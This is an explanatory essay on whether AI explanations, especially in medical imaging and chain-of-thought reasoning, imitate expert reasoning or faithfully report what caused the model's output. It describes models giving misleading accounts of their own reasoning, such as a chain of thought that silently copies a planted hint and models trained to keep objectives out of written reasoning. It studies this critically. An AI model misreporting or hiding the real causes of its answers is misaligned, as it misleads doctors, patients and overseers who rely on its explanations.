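# Explanations That Imitate Expert Reasoning and Explanations Faithful to the Model

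## Two things an explanation can match: the expert and the model

Many AI systems give an explanation along with an answer. A program that reads chest X-rays may report pneumonia and tint part of one lung red. A language model that receives a list of symptoms may write several paragraphs of reasoning before it names a disease. People who build and study such systems want an explanation to make sense to its reader, ideally in the terms a doctor or other expert would use, and also to show what made the system give its answer. An explanation can meet either goal without the other, and readers can't tell from its wording alone which it meets.

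The usual names for these properties are plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. "Reasoning process" is a vague phrase for a machine that multiplies large tables of numbers, and the same pair soon tightened it: Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, recast faithfulness as the accurate attribution of causality to the model. The causal version is easier to work with because it suggests a test. If an explanation gives some feature as the reason for an answer, then changing that feature ought to change the answer. (Other papers write "fidelity", "truthfulness" or "descriptive accuracy" for much the same thing.)

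An explanation can resemble an expert's reasoning without matching the model's. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an added text generator, which learns from explanations that people wrote and then produces a justification for each of the model's outputs. The training pushes the generator towards human-sounding text, but nothing in it ties the text to the model's computation. The result is an expert-like explanation, meaning one that its builders design, train or reward to resemble the reasons an expert would give. Such an explanation may happen to be faithful, but if it leaves out or misstates what produced the answer, it is a rationalisation. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who sees a model's estimate that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful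 explanation may be the worst case here, because its faithfulness has legal consequences.

One form of explanation is a heatmap, or saliency map, a coloured overlay on an image that is meant to show which regions influenced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg treat it as a claim about relevance, so it can be false. A feature attribution expresses the same sort of claim in numbers, giving each input (a blood pressure, a word, a pixel) a score for its contribution to the output. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. The model computes each new word partly from the words it has already written, so the text can influence the answer but is not guaranteed to.

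Accuracy and groundedness are two further properties. An answer is accurate if it is correct, for example if a patient diagnosed with pneumonia has it. An explanation is grounded if it agrees with the patient record, the image or some other source, for example if the image shows a white patch where the text puts one. Medical papers often call groundedness "faithfulness". *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) includes both meanings in one definition of fidelity. It defines fidelity as agreement with the model's decision logic when the explanation accompanies a separate predictive model, and as agreement with the source evidence and domain knowledge used when a generative system works alone. Both checks are sensible, but an explanation can agree with every line of a patient's record and still misreport how the model reached its answer.

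### An invented X-ray classifier

Suppose a classifier responds to only two features of a chest X-ray. One is a lung opacity, a whitish patch that can be a sign of pneumonia. The other is a marker that portable scanners leave on their images. Hospitals wheel portable scanners to patients who are too ill to walk to the radiology department, so in the training data the marker often went with pneumonia, and the model came to rely on it. The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. (Real X-ray models have learned shortcuts of this kind.) The classifier computes

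logit = 0.5 × lung opacity + 3 × portable-scanner marker − 1.5

where each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The standard formula 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)) then turns the logit into a probability.

Suppose a patient's image has both features, so the logit is 2 and the model gives an 88% chance of pneumonia. The accompanying explanation is "There is an opacity in the right lower lobe." This is true of the patient, so it is grounded. If the patient does have pneumonia, the answer is accurate. The explanation is also plausible, because a radiologist would give the same reason. But it misreports the model, whose prediction depends much more on the marker. Erasing the opacity lowers the probability to 82%, while erasing the marker lowers it to 27%.

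*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* has a useful rule for explanations that leave out secondary factors. They are less complete but still faithful, as long as what remains is true of the model and any factor they present as decisive was decisive. By that rule, "mainly the portable-scanner marker" is an acceptable simplification. Even if the opacity contributed something, the opacity sentence isn't acceptable when it stands as the reason for the answer.

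Even in this tiny model, the relative importance of the features depends on how it is measured. On the logit scale, the marker counts six times as much as the opacity (3 against 0.5). Measured by the drop in probability when each feature is erased, it counts nearly ten times as much (61 percentage points against 6). Both figures are faithful to the model, so an attribution should state which measure it uses.

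Next imagine a second classifier with the weights exchanged: 3 for the opacity and 0.5 for the marker.

| Opacity | Marker | Original classifier | Weights exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 88% | 88% |
| absent | present | 82% | 27% |
| present | absent | 27% | 82% |
| absent | absent | 18% | 18% |

For the patient above, the two classifiers return the same number from the same image, and "There is an opacity in the right lower lobe" would suit either as far as a reader could tell. It is faithful to one of them and unfaithful to the other. That gives all four combinations:

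| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | "There is an opacity in the right lower lobe", for the classifier with exchanged weights | "There is an opacity in the right lower lobe", for the original classifier |
| Implausible | "Mainly the portable-scanner marker", for the original classifier | "The left collarbone sits high in the image", for either classifier |

The difference matters for later patients. The original classifier gives 27% to a patient with an opacity who walks to the radiology department, and 82% to a patient with clear lungs who is scanned with a portable machine. A doctor who believed the sentence about the opacity would expect roughly the reverse.

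Asking radiologists whether an explanation looks right therefore can't establish that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also exclude human-written "correct" explanations from tests of faithfulness, because these describe what the model should do, and an explanation method has to work on the model's mistakes too.

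They also exclude something that looks more objective, namely whether people perform better with the explanation than without it. Their invented counterexample is a text heatmap that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions. The highlights would still have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. I̶n̶

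 medical imaging, researchers often turn plausibility into a score. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, measure it as the overlap between a heatmap and the region that an expert marked, and they assess fidelity separately. A heatmap that glowed over the right lower lobe would do well on such an overlap score whichever of the two classifiers lay underneath.

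Researchers disagree about whether plausibility should be scored at all. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) advises against using plausibility to evaluate or tune explanation methods, because selecting for it yields more explanations that sound right but support wrong answers. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) take a milder view in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, regarding faithfulness as crucial in biomedicine and plausibility as important but dispensable.

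Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out information about a large model, so a critic can always find some input on which the explanation doesn't match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call perfect faithfulness a "unicorn" and propose asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

### The same choice in expert systems

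In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that used if-then rules from medical experts to identify the bacteria behind an infection and recommend drugs. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977, describes how MYCIN explained its conclusions. As it ran, the program recorded each goal it pursued, each rule it tried and whether the rule succeeded. If it asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN would print the rule it was working on. In one example, it had already established that the organism was a rod-shaped, gram-negative bacterium that could live with or without oxygen. If the infection had also begun outside hospital, the rule gave "strongly suggestive evidence" for a particular family of bacteria. The doctor could type HOW about any of these facts, and MYCIN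 would show the rule it had used to establish the fact or say that the doctor had supplied it.

MYCIN's explanations were very accurate reports of what the program did, because MYCIN printed the rules it had used. Its developers did not present them as a copy of a doctor's thinking. Scott and colleagues write that such a system "need not be a psychological model", as long as it uses similar knowledge and reaches similar answers.

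The limits of MYCIN's explanations became clear when GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students, used its rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article by Clancey, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could print the rule but not the reason, which it did not contain. Other questions had faithful answers that were of no use to a student. For example, MYCIN often considered one hypothesis before another because it tried rules in numerical order, and the numbers reflected the order in which people had entered them.

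Clancey also found that the experts had trouble explaining the rules. Physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't recalling steps they had gone through. Students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Research has discredited that account, but it is still a good way to remember the fact. So an expert's explanation may not describe the expert's own reasoning either, and a system that imitates expert explanations has the same problem.

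One remedy was to add the medical knowledge that the rules left out. Clancey describes a demonstration program that restated MYCIN's meningitis rules as steps in the course of an infection. For the rule about alcoholism, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs. This is much closer to what a teacher would say, but MYCIN had not reasoned through those steps. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) reclassified such justifications as "post-hoc design rationales", which help people see why someone wrote a rule but don't prove the rule correct.

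William Swartout wanted justifications tied more closely to the program. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), he observed that a trace can show what a program did but not why that was reasonable, because the programmer needs that knowledge only while writing the code and leaves it out of the result. His solution was to have an automatic programmer write the expert system and keep the principles it had worked from. The later Explainable Expert Systems project took the same approach. Moore and Paris, who worked on that project, listed fidelity first in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (1991). Citing Swartout, they wrote that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning to earn trust. They ruled out text that a programmer writes in advance, since it may not be updated when the program changes. Lower on their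 list was "naturalness", the requirement that explanations follow human patterns of discourse. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a 1993 retrospective by Swartout and Moore set out desiderata for explanations and distinguished explaining from justifying.

Wick and Thompson (1992), by contrast, argued in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* that traces suited the engineers who maintained a system but served its users badly. A good explanation often has to reorganise the actual line of reasoning substantially and bring in additional knowledge, so they treated explanation as a problem-solving task of its own. In *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, Wick (1994) writes that the "line of explanation" can therefore differ from the "line of reasoning", and that the explainer may substitute a more understandable method if the system's real one is too complicated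 for a user. Wick defends this by arguing that human experts do the same. They remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from other knowledge, such as textbooks, which may be one reason their explanations are so good.

Given the X-ray and the answer "pneumonia", such an explainer would look for a medically acceptable line of reasoning from one to the other, and it would find the opacity. Whether that is a fault depends on what the user wanted to know. Wick distinguishes world explanations, which concern things like how the heart works, from decision explanations, which concern the steps behind a solution. The sentence about the opacity works well as an explanation of the patient's illness but not of the original classifier's decision, and a reader can easily mistake one for the other.

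In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998), Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues objected to two approaches on engineering grounds. Developers found it a burden to write down all the extra knowledge that Swartout's approach required, and the reconstructive approach had to repeat much of the reasoning that the expert system had already done. Their design kept a separate store of knowledge for explanations, which the expert system filled in as it reasoned, so the explanation was at least tied to the run that produced the answer.

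### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

With a chain of thought, the system that computes the answer also writes the explanation, in fluent prose. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that this explanation needs checking before readers treat it as a trace like MYCIN's. They call an explanation faithful if it is a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, meaning a simplified account that gets the important causes and their relations right but need not mention every internal operation. They break this definition into four conditions.

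Causal relevance means that the written steps affect the answer. If negating a step leaves the answer unchanged, that step had no effect. Causal dependence means that the conclusion comes from the written reasoning and not from some other source. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. The question includes the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model may copy the 32 into its last step and its answer without mentioning the hint, in which case the written steps are not the real reason for the answer. Completeness means that the text discloses all the critical causes, so an explanation that omits the hint is also incomplete.

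The remaining condition, soundness, requires the reasoning to meet the proper standards for its subject, such as logical correctness or conformity with the law. Barez and colleagues write that this is "not a strict requirement", since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but shortly afterwards they describe all four conditions as jointly necessary. These claims are hard to reconcile. "The image carries a portable-scanner marker, so the patient probably has pneumonia" is bad medical reasoning, but it accurately describes how the original X-ray classifier worked. If soundness were necessary, this explanation would not count as faithful, even though it is the kind a hospital most needs to see.

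They include soundness because people sometimes want a model whose causal structure is sound and readable, so that they can learn from it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't affect whether a given report of the model is true. Part of the trouble may be that "soundness" has more than one meaning. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) also makes soundness a component of fidelity, but uses the word to mean that the explanation is truthful to the model, and nobody would dispute that fidelity includes soundness in that sense.

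An unsound step can be a clue that an explanation is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses 13 in the next step without comment and gets the perimeter right. Following the text literally would have given 33, so the model must have done something it didn't write down. If the model had carried the 16 through and answered 33, the text would contain the same mistake but could be completely faithful.

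## Deciding which property the use requires

People want explanations from an X-ray classifier for different purposes. A developer may be looking for faults, a doctor may be deciding whether to treat one patient, and a regulator may be deciding whether hospitals can use the classifier. Writers on medical AI often argue about whether systems need explanations without saying whose purpose they mean, which may be partly why they disagree. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether they do and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, call the debate "too theoretical" and want each system assessed separately. Considering each use separately gives a more definite answer, because each use needs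 some of the properties and can do without others.

### Finding faults in a model

A developer looking for faults needs a faithful explanation, because the fault is in the model. Engineers who take "There is an opacity in the right lower lobe" as the cause of the invented classifier's output have no reason to look at the scanner marker. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a car's vision system registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the accompanying explanation reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe this explanation will debug the wrong failure.

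In a well-known medical case, a model that predicted how severe a patient's pneumonia would become treated asthma as a protective factor, because hospitals had given asthmatic patients such aggressive intensive care that they did well. An explanation that imitated a doctor's reasoning would probably have hidden this, since no doctor would give asthma as a reason for expecting a mild case. The ethicist Alex John London, in a 2019 paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote at length, objects to calling the model biased, because the records showed the risk of death under standard treatment, and these patients did survive with that treatment. He adds that even a simple system would have learned how dangerous asthma is if the data had included the treatments. London's correction is fair, but a hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would still need to find out that the asthmatic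 patients' low scores reflected intensive care.

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin advises using models that people can read directly. She argues that a separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. The usual objection is that readable models predict less well, and London warns that any preference for a less accurate model puts patients at risk. Rudin denies that the more complicated model is necessarily more accurate. Blackman and Veerapen answer that explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best explainable one can at most equal the best one overall. This is true, but it doesn't settle which model will be more accurate in practice. Nobody can search the set of all algorithms, and with limited data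 a narrower search may well find a better model.

Defenders of readable models also expect them to hold up better in new hospitals, because the restrictions make it harder to fit quirks of the training data. Blackman and Veerapen reply that developers already guard against this by testing a model on data they held back from training. But if the held-back images come from the same hospital, they carry the same scanner marker, and the invented classifier would pass. So where a readable model of similar accuracy exists, Rudin's advice suits fault-finding very well. It is harder to follow for language models, and Amann and colleagues note that even a decision tree or a regression is readable only while it stays reasonably small. (Designs that try to combine readability with accuracy come up later.)

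Researchers often look for faults by reading a chain of thought, which assumes that the text is faithful. To estimate how common this assumption is, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent preprints, dated April 2024 to June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chain-of-thought or chain-based reasoning in the abstract. OpenAI's GPT-4o read excerpts from each paper and placed it on a five-level scale. The top two levels were for papers whose central claims would fail if the written reasoning did not reflect the model's computation, for example because the researchers diagnosed errors by reading it. GPT-4o put 217 papers (21.7%) in these two levels, including 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%). Another 15.2% of the full set showed the reasoning to people as an explanation but did not otherwise rely on it.

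These figures are rough. A human annotator classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two agreed to within one level on 80. GPT-4o put ten papers in the top two levels that the annotator placed lower. Nearly all ten used chains of thought inside a method, for instance as a reward signal in training, without claiming that the chains made the model interpretable. If GPT-4o put papers in the top two levels at the same rate in this sample as it did overall, it put about 22 there, and the annotator rejected nearly half of them. Unless GPT-4o also missed many papers that make explicit claims, 21.7% overstates their share. Barez and colleagues made extra checks, some by hand, on the papers from medicine and other high-stakes fields. But only 35 papers were medical, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 26% to 56% around the medical figure.

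### Checking one recommendation at the bedside

A doctor at the bedside can check an explanation against the patient. If it points to an opacity in the right lower lobe, the doctor can look at the lung, and the opacity is a reason to suspect pneumonia whether or not the model used it. Barez and colleagues report that other researchers hold a similar view. A model might reach the right diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data and then justify it with textbook medicine. The justification would be wrong about how the model reached the diagnosis but could still help a doctor understand and verify it. Barez and colleagues reply that it could also lead to too much trust and mask systematic errors.

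Both points are right, as the patient with an 88% chance of pneumonia shows. A doctor who finds the opacity has confirmed a real reason for the diagnosis, but not the 88% figure. Most of that number comes from the scanner marker, although it looks like a second reader's opinion of the lung. So a textbook justification can help the doctor judge the diagnosis, as long as its reasons hold for the patient, but it doesn't show how much weight the score deserves. To judge that, the doctor needs a faithful explanation or good evidence of how often such scores are right in patients like this one.

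Reasons that are true of the patient can also mislead if they are one-sided. A system that searches for evidence supporting a diagnosis will usually find some, because symptoms like cough and fever fit many illnesses. An explanation meant for checking the diagnosis should therefore include the findings that count against it.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues against scoring explanations by plausibility, and its objection applies even to reasonably faithful methods. People trust a decision more when its explanation looks right, so making all explanations more convincing also increases trust in wrong decisions. The paper adds that human reasons are a poor standard for judging explanations, because people and models reach decisions differently. Plausibility was still the most common criterion in a review the paper cites, measured in 68 of the 181 papers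 between 2014 and 2020 that proposed a new explanation method and tested it quantitatively.

It proposes instead that plausibility should track correctness, so that explanations look convincing when the answer is right and odd when it is wrong. This is a sensible target for a doctor checking a recommendation, but it doesn't require faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heatmaps, which lit up punctuation marks whenever the model was wrong, would meet this target perfectly. However, a builder who could reliably make explanations look odd for wrong answers could already detect those answers, and could display a warning instead.

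Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam were more sceptical in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current explanation methods can't show that an individual decision is sound, and that hospitals should rely instead on thorough validation, which tests the system's performance on many patients. But people may not make good use of a system even when it performs well, as a case from Copenhagen shows.

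A city's emergency line has a system that analyses calls and alerts the dispatcher if it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers alone recognise about three quarters of cardiac arrests. In a study of past calls described by Amann and colleagues, the system recognised more of them, and sooner. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise a significantly larger share than those who didn't. They rarely acted adequately on the alerts, although they knew how well the system had performed. Amann and colleagues suspect that the dispatchers didn't trust the system, which may have been because it gave many false alarms and no explanations. They think a dispatcher who disagrees with an unexplained alert can only obey or ignore it, so the system doesn't really support a decision.

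One suggestion is to highlight the words that most influenced the alert. This might have helped, but the trial did not test it. The dispatchers already had a good way to check an alert, which was to follow protocol and ask the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. That question tests the alert itself and works without any explanation. Highlighted words could still be useful if they drew attention to something the dispatcher had dismissed earlier in the call, even if those words had not set off the alert.

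### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians' requests fit the bedside use fairly closely. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in intensive care in Australia, and showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. For each of two patients, participants saw the three main factors behind the prediction according to each of two explanation methods, which disagreed. In one case, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm, but the second method's list left it out.

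The disagreement didn't trouble the participants much if the alert was accurate. Six of the 14 said in some form that they trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because staff would have to examine the patient anyway. Seven wanted explanations that fitted their understanding of the patient, and four valued a plausible explanation that could confirm or challenge their view. Ten asked for information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate. Length of stay was a poor factor to list because everyone on the ward already knows that long stays are risky. Six wanted to know how certain the system was or where it might be biased. Participants also thought that junior staff would need explanations more than senior staff, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that the need fades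 as people get used to a system.

Most of these requests concern the patient or the system's reliability, and a faithful account of the model would meet only some of them. But this doesn't show that clinicians can safely do without one, because every prediction in the scenarios was correct. The interviews therefore could not show what happens when a convincing explanation accompanies a false alarm. The sample was also small, the researchers recruited some participants through existing contacts, and none of the participants had used an AI-driven decision tool at work. Experiments would be needed to test whether the explanations people say they want are the ones that improve their decisions, since the two may differ.

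### Teaching and informing patients

A student learning medicine needs an explanation that is medically correct and, if it concerns a real case, grounded in that case. Faithfulness to the model adds little. Clancey's work on GUIDON showed this, since MYCIN's accurate traces left out the medical reasons that students needed. Faithfulness matters more when someone hopes to learn something new from the model. If a classifier predicts a disease better than specialists can, they may want to know what its predictions rely on, and a textbook justification would only repeat what they already know. They need a faithful explanation and then separate medical research, because a feature that influences a prediction need not cause the disease. Amann and colleagues warn that clinicians can easily mistake such a correlation for a cause.

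Patients usually need less detail about the model. Writers who oppose a general requirement for explanations point out that informed consent has always depended on knowing a treatment's risks and benefits, not how it works. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors already treat patients for illnesses of unknown cause, and no one regards the consent as invalid. Their opponents reply that patients can't weigh a recommendation against their own values unless they know which factors mattered. This reply seems stronger for choices between treatments than for diagnoses. A patient who cares most about staying mobile will want to know whether an operation was recommended on the assumption that living longer matters most.

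Most patients, then, need only a truthful statement of what the system does, how accurate it is for people like them and how much it influenced the doctor. Faithfulness matters when the doctor also says why the computer reached its answer. "The scan shows an opacity, so I think you have pneumonia" is an honest explanation of the doctor's own view. "The computer found pneumonia because of the opacity" is false for the original classifier. There is less evidence on what patients want. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) combined 44 studies with more than 1,000 participants and found that the studies under-represented patients.

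### Contesting a decision

Someone who contests a decision wants to know whether it rested on a mistake or an improper reason. Suppose a scoring system puts a patient low on the list for a scarce treatment because of a wrong entry in the medical record. If the explanation cites the patient's age instead, the patient may argue about age and never find the wrong entry. A person contesting a decision therefore needs a faithful explanation that includes every decisive factor, even one that sounds bad.

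Blackman and Veerapen think critics confuse unexplained systems with automatic ones. If a person consults the system but makes the final decision, the patient can ask that person for reasons and challenge them. This works to the extent that the person had reasons other than the system's score. If the person decided because of the score, respectable medical reasons written afterwards would be a rationalisation, and the patient would again be contesting reasons that didn't produce the decision.

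People do this without any help from computers, which leads to a common objection. Doctors also give reasons that were not their real ones, as Clancey noticed with the experts behind MYCIN, and psychologists have found that people often explain their choices plausibly but wrongly. So why hold a model to a higher standard? Barez and colleagues offer three replies:

- In critical fields, others can check people's accounts against direct evidence such as official documents and licences, while users often rely on a chain of thought with no such check.
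- People do not normally undergo training to separate what they think from what they say, whereas developers can train a model, even by accident, to keep its objectives out of its written reasoning.
- Law and morality forbid inspecting a person's thoughts at will, but allow researchers to inspect a model's internal activity, so matching the two is a feasible technical goal.

The reply about cross-checking supports checking models more than it supports expecting faithfulness from them. A model is in one respect easier to check than a doctor, because an investigator can erase the scanner marker and run the model again. The reply about training describes a risk that some models may not have. The reply about inspection is sound in principle, but Barez and colleagues themselves report that the more detailed methods often scale poorly. They don't mention that a shortcut in a widely sold model can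 affect patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, whereas one doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients.

The objection does show that explanations don't have to be faithful for every purpose. A model's reconstructed reasons, like a consultant's, can teach a student or help a colleague check a diagnosis. But the objection doesn't hold for finding faults or for contested decisions, where the reader needs to know the actual cause. Courts and hospital inquiries don't simply accept a doctor's stated reasons in those situations either.

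### Approving a device

A regulator mainly has to know whether a device works, and London argues that doctors have long accepted treatments on that basis. They prescribe many drugs whose mechanisms they don't understand, because trials have shown that the drugs help. London thinks that rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results, and that opaque but accurate AI should meet the same standard.

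Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen reply that trial results carry over to new places more easily for a drug than for a model. One eye-disease model outperformed specialists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand it couldn't grade many images because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen answer that openness about training data and testing reveals such limits, and that a wrong answer can come with a rational-looking explanation anyway. That seems right for the lighting problem. Tests at a hospital with different habits would also expose the scanner-marker fault, but only if the testers thought to choose such a hospital. With a faithful explanation of the model, they would know what to vary. Approval therefore requires validation, and faithful explanations help testers decide what the validation should cover.

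United States law connects explanation with approval more directly, because explanation affects whether a program counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), was issued on 29 January and replaced a version from 6 January. The guidance is not itself binding, but it interprets a statute that exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One criterion is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images fails another criterion, so the invented X-ray classifier would remain a device however well its outputs were explained.

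The FDA might not enforce its device requirements against a modern program like MYCIN. The FDA (2026) gives the example of a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The agency does not intend to enforce the requirements against this program if it otherwise meets the criteria.

The word "basis" could mean the medical grounds for a recommendation or the causes of the program's output. The FDA's advice mostly fits the medical reading, though it also covers general information about the software. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends stating the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describing in plain language how developers built and validated the algorithm. An article in the National Law Review adds to this list relevant information about the individual patient and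 what is known or unknown about the case. According to another article there, the January 2026 guidance takes into account how automated the software is and how little time the professional has. None of this tests whether an explanation reports the cause of a single output. One could still argue that reasons the program never used are not the basis of its recommendation.

The European Union's AI Act comes somewhat closer to requiring information about the model. In the text published in 2024, Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. (A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital.) The provider must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any ability the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output.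 The words "where applicable" suggest that the Act does not require an explanation of each output. Article 86 gives some people affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. This provision comes closest to requiring the real reasons, but the deployer must give them, and the article sets no test of faithfulness.

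The right in Article 86 covers only uses listed in the Act's Annex III. In the 2024 text these include classifying emergency calls, so a system like Copenhagen's would probably qualify. Medical devices fall under Annex I, so an X-ray classifier that was high-risk only for that reason would not qualify. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, an amendment passed in 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

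A builder may therefore follow either set of rules and still produce an explanation that is unfit for its purpose. The table lists the properties each use requires, whether or not the law requires them.

| Use | What the explanation must be | Is faithfulness required? | What else the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in a model | Faithful, even if it sounds strange | Yes | Tests on altered inputs |
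| Checking a diagnosis against the patient | Grounded and medically sound, with the evidence against | No | Access to the patient or image, and time to look |
| Deciding how much weight a score deserves | Faithful, if the reader relies on it for this | Yes, unless validation can do the job | Accuracy figures for similar patients |
| Teaching established medicine | Medically correct and clear | No | A teacher or textbook to check it against |
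| Learning something new from a model | Faithful | Yes | Medical research into cause and effect |
| Informing a patient | Truthful about the system's role, accuracy and risks | Only for claims about why the system gave its answer | A doctor who can give their own reasons |
| Contesting a decision | Faithful, with all decisive factors | Yes | The data used, and a way to correct it |
| Approving a device | Faithful, where it guides the choice of tests | Useful, but no substitute for validation | Trials in the places where people will use it |

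## Finding out how an expert-like explanation was made

Before testing an explanation, a buyer can ask how the developer produced it. This often shows whether the explanation could have reported the cause of the model's output. Developers make expert-like explanations in four main ways. They train a model on reasons that experts gave, have a second model write the reasons, reward reasoning text for its clinical quality, or reward whatever people approve of. One product may combine several of these. In each case, it helps to trace the paths from the input to the output and to the explanation, and look for where they separate.

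### Training on experts' reasons

The most direct method is to collect cases that have both a correct answer and an expert's reason, and to train one network to produce both. The developer minimises a joint loss:

L = L_answer + λ · L_explanation

L_answer measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones, L_explanation measures how far its explanations are from the experts', and λ sets the weight given to L_explanation.

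A network can have a low L even if its diagnosis and its stated reason depend on different features. Suppose the diagnosis output responds only to the portable-scanner marker and the reason output responds only to the opacity, and that in the training images the two features always appear together, and only in patients with pneumonia. Each output can then give the right label a probability of 95% on every image. The usual loss for each would be −ln(0.95), or about 0.05, and with λ = 1 the total would be about 0.10. A network that used the opacity for both outputs, with the same confidence, would have the same total loss.

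Raising λ makes the network copy the experts more closely, but it doesn't connect the copied reason to the diagnosis, because each term only compares one output with its own label. Developers often let both outputs share the network's early layers. This makes the opacity available to the diagnosis output, which may well start to use it but can also keep using the marker.

With this design, a reader might at least notice a fault. For a patient with an opacity who walks to the radiology department, the model would give the reason "There is an opacity in the right lower lobe" and the answer "no pneumonia". Some designs make such mismatches rare or impossible, so readers lose that warning even though the fault remains.

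*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that identifies birds and explains its identifications. It adds a sentence generator to a classifier that recognised 200 species with 84% accuracy. The generator receives the classifier's image features and predicted species. Part of the training loss pushes the generator to predict the words people used to describe each photograph. The other part rewards sentences that single out the species. A separate program reads only the sentence, and the reward is the probability it gives to the correct species. For a western grebe, "a large bird with a white neck and black back" would get a low reward because it also fits an albatross, while mentioning the grebe's red eye would get a higher one.

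This training doesn't depend on whether the classifier used the eye. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish "introspection" explanations, which describe how a model reached its output, from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visual evidence fits the output, and they chose to build justification explanations. The people who wrote the training sentences were only describing birds, not giving reasons for a classification. The generator is also given the species it has to justify, which Hendricks and colleagues consider an advantage because it can help distinguish a red eye from a red eyebrow. When the classifier is wrong, being given the wrong species could presumably make the generator mention a feature that the bird doesn't have.

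IBM's *TED* framework (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2018) combines each answer and its reason into one label and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the combined labels. If a hospital recommends treatment A for two different reasons, "A for reason 1" and "A for reason 2" become separate labels. As long as the training labels are consistent, the system can't give a reason that belongs to a different answer.

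An explanation can share a cause with the model's answer and still be unfaithful, because it can name the wrong cause. For example, a TED version of the X-ray classifier could have the labels "pneumonia, because of an opacity" and "no pneumonia, because the lungs are clear", and choose the first whenever it detected the scanner marker. The marker would then cause both the answer and the explanation, but the explanation would cite an opacity.

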